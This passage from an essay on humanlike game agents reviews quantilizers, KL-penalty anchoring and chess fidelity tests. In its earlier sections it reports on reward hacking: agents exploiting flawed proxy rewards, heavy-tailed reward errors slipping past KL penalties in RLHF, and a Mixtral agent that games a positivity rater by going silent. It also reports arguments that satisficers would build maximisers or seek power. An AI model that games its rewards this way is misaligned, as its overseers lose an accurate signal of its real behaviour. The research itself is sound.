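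A quantilizer is easy to approximate when there is a model of human play to sample from. The same comment on *explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing several actions from the base policy and taking the best. With five draws, the agent would play the fourth move in this position 23 percent of the time and the second move 66 percent. It is less clear how to approximate a quantilizer for systems that don't choose from a short list of moves. A commenter in a Forethought discussion considers quantilizer training an open problem.

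### Quantilizers built on human demonstrations

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested quantilizing in a small grid world. Some tiles gave a true reward of 0.9, while one faulty tile displayed a reward of 1 but gave a true reward of 0. An agent trained by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent its time on the faulty tile and averaged a true reward below 0.01 in one setup. The quantilizing agent received similar displayed rewards but often stayed on a good tile, so its true reward was much higher, though it varied a lot between runs.

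No people were involved in that test. Carey used human demonstrations in three simulated tasks and gave the agents a flawed proxy in each.

| Task | Real aim | Proxy reward | What the maximizing agent did | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Drive out of a valley quickly | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
| Hopper | Hop forward without falling | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
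| Video Pinball | Score without trapping the ball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept a top fraction ranging from a half to a hundredth, and trained a network to imitate only those demonstrations. Each demonstration was a whole attempt at the task, so this method avoided limits that multiply with every action.

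The quantilizers achieved more of the real aim than the maximizing agent in all three tasks. Only the 1 percent quantilizer in Hopper did substantially better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the maximizing agent is the only baseline it outperformed in all three.

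The amount of data may explain part of this pattern. The top 1 percent of demonstrations is about 38 attempts in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and only 4 in Video Pinball, which is very little to train a network on. Carey notes that Video Pinball was a favorable case in theory, because its hidden penalty can only lower the agent's score. Taylor's guarantee requires an upper limit like this on whatever the proxy leaves out. Carey proved that only imitation offers any guarantee if the missing part can be arbitrarily good or bad.

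These results favor simple imitation for a game opponent when the demonstrations already show the desired behavior. A quantilizer is useful when enough of the demonstrations are clearly better than average.

### Rare rewards that a KL penalty barely notices

Developers of language models use the same formula as piKL. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to maximize a reward that stands in for human approval, minus a penalty for diverging from the original model. Two theoretical results give conditions under which the penalty fails.

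Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. They consider errors with a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose that under the original policy, the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. An agent can raise its average reward by 10 if it obtains a reward of at least 1,000 in one case out of 100. The KL divergence from the original policy is then only about 0.15. If the agent instead gets the same increase from rewards above one million in one case out of 100,000, the divergence falls to about 0.0003. By seeking rarer and larger errors, the agent can increase its proxy reward without limit for almost no KL penalty, while the true value stays the same.

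This doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of a reward above t is e^(−t), the divergence is about 10 in both cases. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit when the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models for language and found that the rewards looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would give an unusually high reward. Producing the best of these texts 1 percent of the time would have resulted in a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and they think the independence assumption is probably false in practice. So they don't conclude that the penalty explains why this kind of training works as well as it does.

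Heavy tails are not a concern when the reward is a win chance, which can't exceed 100 percent. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that a divergence of 0.0003 can change the average win chance by at most 1.2 percentage points. Errors can still do damage, as the position above shows, but exploiting them incurs a penalty. This bound may not hold for a system that maximizes spending, because a few players may spend far more than everyone else. Capping the reward would restore the bound, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can itself distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid making a huge loss even larger.

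### Imitators that leave room for unfamiliar actions

The other problem is that the anchor policy is only a model of people. Training ensures that an imitator gives reasonable probability to what people do, but not that it rules out everything people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a good imitator in an unfamiliar situation should leave some probability on many actions, because it can't be sure what a person would do. An agent that maximizes reward can then choose whichever of those actions earns the most reward.

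The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that weighs every possible program as an explanation of human behavior and favors short ones. After an unprecedented event, such an imitator can't rule out that people will switch to some simple new behavior. Maximizing a reward is simple to describe, so the agent can switch to it with only a modest KL divergence from the imitator. More training data barely helps, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

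Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was an automatic rating of how positive the student's replies sounded. Unmodified Mixtral served as both the student and the anchor policy. Each conversation had a total KL divergence budget of either 10 or 20.

The agent learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply, which the rater scored as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget establishing the silence at the start of the conversation. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. A budget of 10 is enough to switch completely to a behavior that the anchor produces once in e^10, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers behave this way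 even that often. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral above the agent with a budget of 20 in 89 percent of cases.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit what an imitator fails to rule out. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test the claim that maximizing behavior is itself simple, because silence is simple for other reasons.

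This problem is less severe in board games because the agent can only make legal moves. At worst, an imitator's uncertainty leads to a strange or overly strong move. Human data are also plentiful, but most chess positions after the opening are new, so a network has to estimate how people would play them. Suppose nobody would ever find the fourth move in the position above, but the network gives it a probability of 1 percent. The agent would play it 26 percent of the time with λ = 0.1 and 2 percent of the time with λ = 0.5.

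The divergence also adds up over a game, and piKL penalizes each departure from human play without limiting the total. With λ = 0.1, the agent's policy in that position diverges from human play by 1.4, so 35 similar moves would total nearly 50, far above the budgets in the Mixtral experiment.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It considers several plausible models of human behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. They proved that, with high probability, an agent that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the real people as it is to the imitator. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently. A game designer can get some of the benefit by removing every move that people are unlikely enough to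 play, and the Diplomacy agents did something similar when they considered only the 30 most likely sets of orders. An agent restricted in this way can never play a good move that few people find.

### Is a satisficer stable?

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a satisficing agent can still have a reason to behave in extreme ways, even though it seems to have no reason to seek more once it has enough. Its example is an agent whose goal is an expected total of nine paperclips, which it meets once it is 90 percent sure of having made ten. If this agent could rewrite itself, it would have a reason to become a maximizer, because a maximizer is more certain to keep meeting the target. It could also leave itself unchanged and build a separate maximizer. MIRI discusses this objection too.

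One reply is to give the target an upper limit. An agent that wants between eight and eleven paperclips has good reason not to hand the job to a maximizer, which would overshoot. But the agent could still use unlimited resources recounting its paperclips to become slightly more certain of the number.

MIRI's reply relies on quantilizers. An agent that has to reach a threshold may find that building a maximizer is an effective way to do it. A quantilizer has no threshold and instead draws from what a base policy would do, so if people in its position would almost never build a maximizer, it will rarely build one either. This protection depends on the base policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes among its cases a quantilizer whose base policy treats all outcomes as equally likely. That base policy isn't based on human habits, so seizing power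 is not unusual under it.

Dima and colleagues' agent can start as a satisficer, with an interval from some minimum up to the highest reachable total. As the interval shifts and shrinks during the task, its upper end can fall below that total. The agent then has to avoid the maximizing policy, which an ordinary satisficer could still follow.

A simpler form of the objection applies to games, even though a chess program can't rewrite itself or build another agent. A program told to score at least half the points against a beginner can do so by playing at full strength. In the position above, a satisficer that wants a win chance of at least 50 percent may play the first, second or fourth move, and its goal allows it to choose the fourth every time.

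An upper limit on the score fixes this, since a program that must score about half the points can't win every game. It may still use superhuman calculation to keep the game level, and a person could find that as alien as losing. A designer who wants a humanlike opponent may therefore also need to limit the program's search, so that it doesn't rely on moves no person would find.

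## Measuring whether an agent plays as intended

An agent's fidelity is how closely it matches the skill level, style or conduct its designers intended. Each measure used in these cases covers one part of fidelity and can miss the rest.

| Measure | What it should check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Move-matching accuracy | Whether the agent's likeliest move is the human one | How it divides the remaining probability |
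| Average −log p penalty | Whether its probabilities fit human choices | How it plays if it doesn't draw moves from them |
| Average size of mistakes | Whether it errs as badly as people do | Whether it makes the same mistakes |
| Skill calibration error | Matched strength | How the results came about |
| Time in contact with other cars | Fair conduct | Who was at fault, and blocking without contact |
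| Observers' judgments | Whether it seems human | Stereotypes that observers hold about machines |
| Rematches and continued play | Enjoyment | Why people kept playing |

### Why the most likely move is an imperfect target

Suppose 60 percent of players capture in some position and 40 percent retreat. A model that always captures matches 60 percent of their moves. A model that imitates the players, capturing 60 percent of the time and retreating 40 percent, matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent. Two players picked at random also agree 52 percent of the time, so the imitator scores lower than the first model even though it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other.

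Researchers usually avoid this problem by testing the model's top choice, even if the agent draws its moves at random when it plays. Both models then score 60 percent, so the measure doesn't distinguish them.

The average negative log-likelihood can measure how well a model predicts people's moves. For each move, the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the move the person played. The table shows the result for several models of the same position.

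| Probability of capturing / retreating | Accuracy of the top choice | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 51% / 49% | 60% | 0.69 |
| 90% / 10% | 60% | 0.98 |
| 99% / 1% | 60% | 1.85 |
| 100% / 0% | 60% | Infinite |
| 45% / 55% | 40% | 0.72 |

The faithful model's penalty is −0.6 × log 0.6 − 0.4 × log 0.4, or 0.67, which is the lowest possible. The model in the last row has the wrong top choice and the lowest accuracy, but its penalty is lower than the 90/10 model's because its probabilities are closer to human behavior.

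A cruder remedy is to count how often the human move is among the model's top five. For players rated below 1100, Kumar S reports that Otter's top five include it 86 percent of the time. This shows that the model ranks plausible moves highly, but not whether it accurately predicts how often people choose each one.

A single move can distort the average penalty. One human move to which the model gave a probability of one in a billion adds 0.02 to the average over 1,000 moves, which is more than some of the improvements researchers report. The penalty also measures the policy's probabilities, and an agent may not choose its moves according to them. Maia plays only its most probable move, so it would never retreat in this position even if its probabilities were perfect.

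### The ceiling on accuracy

A model given only the players' rating can match at most 60 percent of moves in this position. If that is because 60 percent of the players always capture and the rest always retreat, a model also given each player's identity could match every move. If instead each player captures 60 percent of the time, knowing the player's identity would not improve the predictions.

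The ceiling depends on the information the model is given. Models of individual players and models given the clock time both improved on models without that information, so some of what looked like randomness was predictable.

*CogniPlay* (Rautureau and Piette, 2025) criticizes the original Maia results for giving no ceiling on prediction accuracy, and suggests estimating one from the self-consistency of the data, meaning how often people make the same choice in the same position. The obvious method is to average the most popular move's share across positions that occur repeatedly, but this overestimates the ceiling when each position has few recorded games. For example, if people choose one move 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, the most popular move in a sample of two games has an average share of 76 percent, because the two choices often agree by chance.

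Counting how often players agree avoids this bias. If two randomly chosen players of the same rating agree in 52 percent of cases, the ceiling must lie between 52 percent and 72 percent (the square root of 0.52). The true value here is 60 percent. With more players per position, one can narrow the range by finding the most popular move in half of the games and checking how often it occurs in the other half.

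Repeated positions are hard to find because most are in the opening, which the standard tests leave out. Researchers would have to show the same middlegame positions to many people of similar rating. The best model, Maia-3 by Monroe and colleagues, reached 57.1 percent, so the ceiling on that test is at least about that high. Gains shrank as their models grew, which could mean that the ceiling is near or only that this design has reached its limit.

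### Mistakes of the right size

An agent can be right on average because its errors cancel out. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) tested for this by comparing the quality of human and model moves under different levels of time pressure in 329,000 positions. Human moves were on average 0.60 pawns worse than the best move when players had plenty of time, and 1.36 pawns worse when they had almost none.

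A model given the clock as input stayed close to the human figures throughout. A model without it played too weakly when there was plenty of time and too strongly when there was little, and was 0.15 pawns too good under the most severe time pressure. This supports the earlier explanation of Allie's late blunders, since Allie isn't given the clock either.

An agent can match the average size of human mistakes without making the kinds of mistakes humans make. A designer could adjust Stockfish's random errors until it loses an average of 0.60 pawns per move, and it would still miss obvious recaptures.

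### What position-by-position tests leave out

In the usual test, the model predicts each move of a human game, and the next position comes from that game whatever the model predicted. In a real game, the agent's own moves affect the positions it faces later. If 1 percent of its moves are ones that no person would make, about 30 percent of its games will contain at least one such move within 35 turns. After that move, the game is in positions that people would not have reached, where the agent may predict human play less well and so make more strange moves.

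Researchers call this covariate shift. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes it in engine chess, where a network learns from games played with search but then plays without it. Because the network is weaker than its teacher, it reaches different positions from those it learned from. One could test a humanlike agent for covariate shift by taking positions from its own games and asking people of the intended rating what they would play.

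Whole games can also differ from human games even if each move is plausible. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) modeled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, without using any games they had played against one another. The models then played 10,000 games for each of the 28 pairings. Hanna compared these with 1,609 real games using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a real pairing produced 50 percent wins, 30 percent draws and 20 percent losses, and the models produced 40, 40 and 20, the distance would be 0.1.

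Hanna tried two ways of personalizing a general model of elite play. One replaced the rating input with a vector learned for each player, and the other adjusted the probabilities of the five likeliest moves. By the −log p penalty, both worked for all eight players, in that each player's own model predicted their moves better than any of the other seven did. Their games came out differently:

| Models used | Distance from real results | Distance from real openings |
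|---|---|---|
| General model for both players | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Personal vectors | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Adjusted move probabilities | 0.16 | 0.44 |

Adjusting the probabilities made the openings much more like the real ones but didn't improve the results. Personal vectors slightly improved both. A better prediction score therefore didn't indicate which features of a game a model would reproduce.

The remaining distances are inflated because each pairing had only 25 to 131 real games. Hanna calculated that samples this small would produce distances of about 0.10 for results and 0.32 to 0.38 for openings even if the models were perfect. Part of the improvement in openings also came from this effect. With this effect subtracted, the openings distance fell from 0.17 to 0.12.

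The prediction test also differed from actual play in two ways. In the test of the second method, Hanna added the human move to the list when it was not among the five candidates, about 5 percent of the time, even though the model could not have played that move in a game. All the models used Stockfish to make poor moves less likely during games, but not in the prediction test. Prediction scores are more informative when researchers test the same rule that chooses the agent's moves.

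### Opponents who learn, and missing data

Position tests can't show whether a person could learn to exploit an agent, and short matches rarely can either. In Zhang and colleagues' test of Allie, people played an average of about three games each, so few had time to find and exploit a weakness. Maia is especially vulnerable because once its opening book ends, a player who has found a winning line can repeat it.

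A designer can look for such weaknesses by training another program to beat the agent. For example, Bakhtin and colleagues trained BRBot to beat an imitation of human Diplomacy players. This is a harsh test because a program can practice against the agent far more than a person would.

Test data can also omit situations that matter or include players who aren't people. The standard chess tests leave out moves made with little time left, so they can't show how an agent plays under time pressure. *Matilda* filters out bots and flagged accounts. Otherwise, a model could have scored well at predicting "human" moves at the top ratings by playing like an engine.

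### When good scores disagree

Adaptive search greatly reduced Allie's calibration error but barely changed its accuracy at predicting moves. Jacob and colleagues report a similar gap between prediction and strength in Go, where agents that imitated top experts had not ranked above the middle of the expert range on online servers.

Evenly matched results don't prove that an agent plays like a human. Minibal, for example, made a one-sided contest nearly even without learning anything from people. A low calibration error also doesn't guarantee that individual players get an even match. An agent that always beats half the players in a 200-point group and always loses to the other half scores 50 percent overall, so its error for that group is zero.

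Human likeness, in turn, is not evidence of enjoyment or learning, neither of which the navigation and MLMove studies measured.

### A blind test in chess

Zhang and colleagues' players knew that Allie was a bot. In *Turing Tests in Chess* (Eisma, Koerts and de Winter, 2024), 24 people played without knowing what their opponents were. Each played two games against each of four opponents and then judged whether the opponent was a human or an engine. A person entered every opponent's moves at a steady pace of about ten seconds per move, so timing could not reveal which opponents were engines. The games began from level positions after nine moves, which ruled out memorized openings.

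| Opponent | Games in which the player judged it human |
|---|---|
| Human rated about 1136 | 34 of 48 (71%) |
| Maia 1100 | 33 of 48 (69%) |
| Stockfish at skill level 4 | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Stockfish at full strength | 12 of 48 (25%) |

This is the most direct evidence that Maia seems more human than a weakened engine. But the players had an average rating of 1564, so the human opponent and Maia were both much weaker than most of them, while both versions of Stockfish were stronger. Players who assumed that weak opponents were human and strong ones were engines would have produced much the same results. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The kind of mistake may also have mattered, because players thinking aloud used words such as "strange" and "odd" more often against the weakened Stockfish than against any other opponent, including the full-strength version.

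The near tie between Maia and the human is also imprecise, because with 48 games each, chance could easily shift the difference by 18 percentage points in either direction. Only one person served as the human opponent. Some players took a simple mistake as a sign of a person, while others took it as a sign of an engine set to a low level.

Shorter tests are easier to run but reveal less. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, showed observers segments of ten half-moves and report that their model passed as human in most trials. Five moves by each side are too few to expose a late blunder or the lack of a plan. A pass rate is also hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison, since the real person in Eisma and colleagues' test passed only 71 percent of the time. Rautureau and Piette propose asking observers to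 rate qualities such as aggressiveness or the use of traps against a human baseline. A designer could learn more from those ratings than from a verdict of "human" or "engine."

### What a fuller test would contain

A fuller test would randomly assign each player to face the agent, a weakened engine or another person, with the opponent's rating matching the player's. Researchers would tell half of each group what they were facing. Eisma and colleagues note that people prefer human opponents for psychological reasons, so this knowledge may change how much players enjoy the same moves. Researchers could use the uninformed half to judge how human and enjoyable the play itself seems, and the informed half to judge how people respond to the agent as a product. All players would agree beforehand to possibly facing a program.

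The opponents should use their own thinking times and resign when they choose. The test also needs far more than 48 games per opponent, because reliably distinguishing an agent that passes 60 percent of the time from people who pass 70 percent of the time would take about 350 independent judgments of each. Lichess bans engine help except on accounts marked as bots, so a blind test of that size would need a site's cooperation.

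Each player would then play the same opponent perhaps 30 times. If the agent did worse in the last ten games than in the first ten, while human opponents did about as well in both, players had probably learned to exploit the agent. Hu and colleagues tested cooperation in a similar way by having Hanabi experts play repeatedly with the same agents.

The last part would measure learning, which none of the chess experiments described here has done. After several months of practice, players would face new human opponents, since doing better against the practice partner might only mean they had learned its weaknesses. If rating changes over that time had a standard deviation of 100 points, detecting an average benefit of 20 points would take about 400 players in each group.

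The researchers would also have to decide whether to fix the hours of practice. With equal hours, the comparison shows which opponent people learn more from per game. If people can play as much as they like, they may learn more from a more enjoyable opponent simply because they play it more. Eisma and colleagues suggest that a humanlike opponent is most useful for learning to exploit human mistakes, while a superhuman engine is better for analysis and preparation. Researchers could test this by giving players positions in which a person has just made a common mistake and counting how often each group finds the reply that punishes it.
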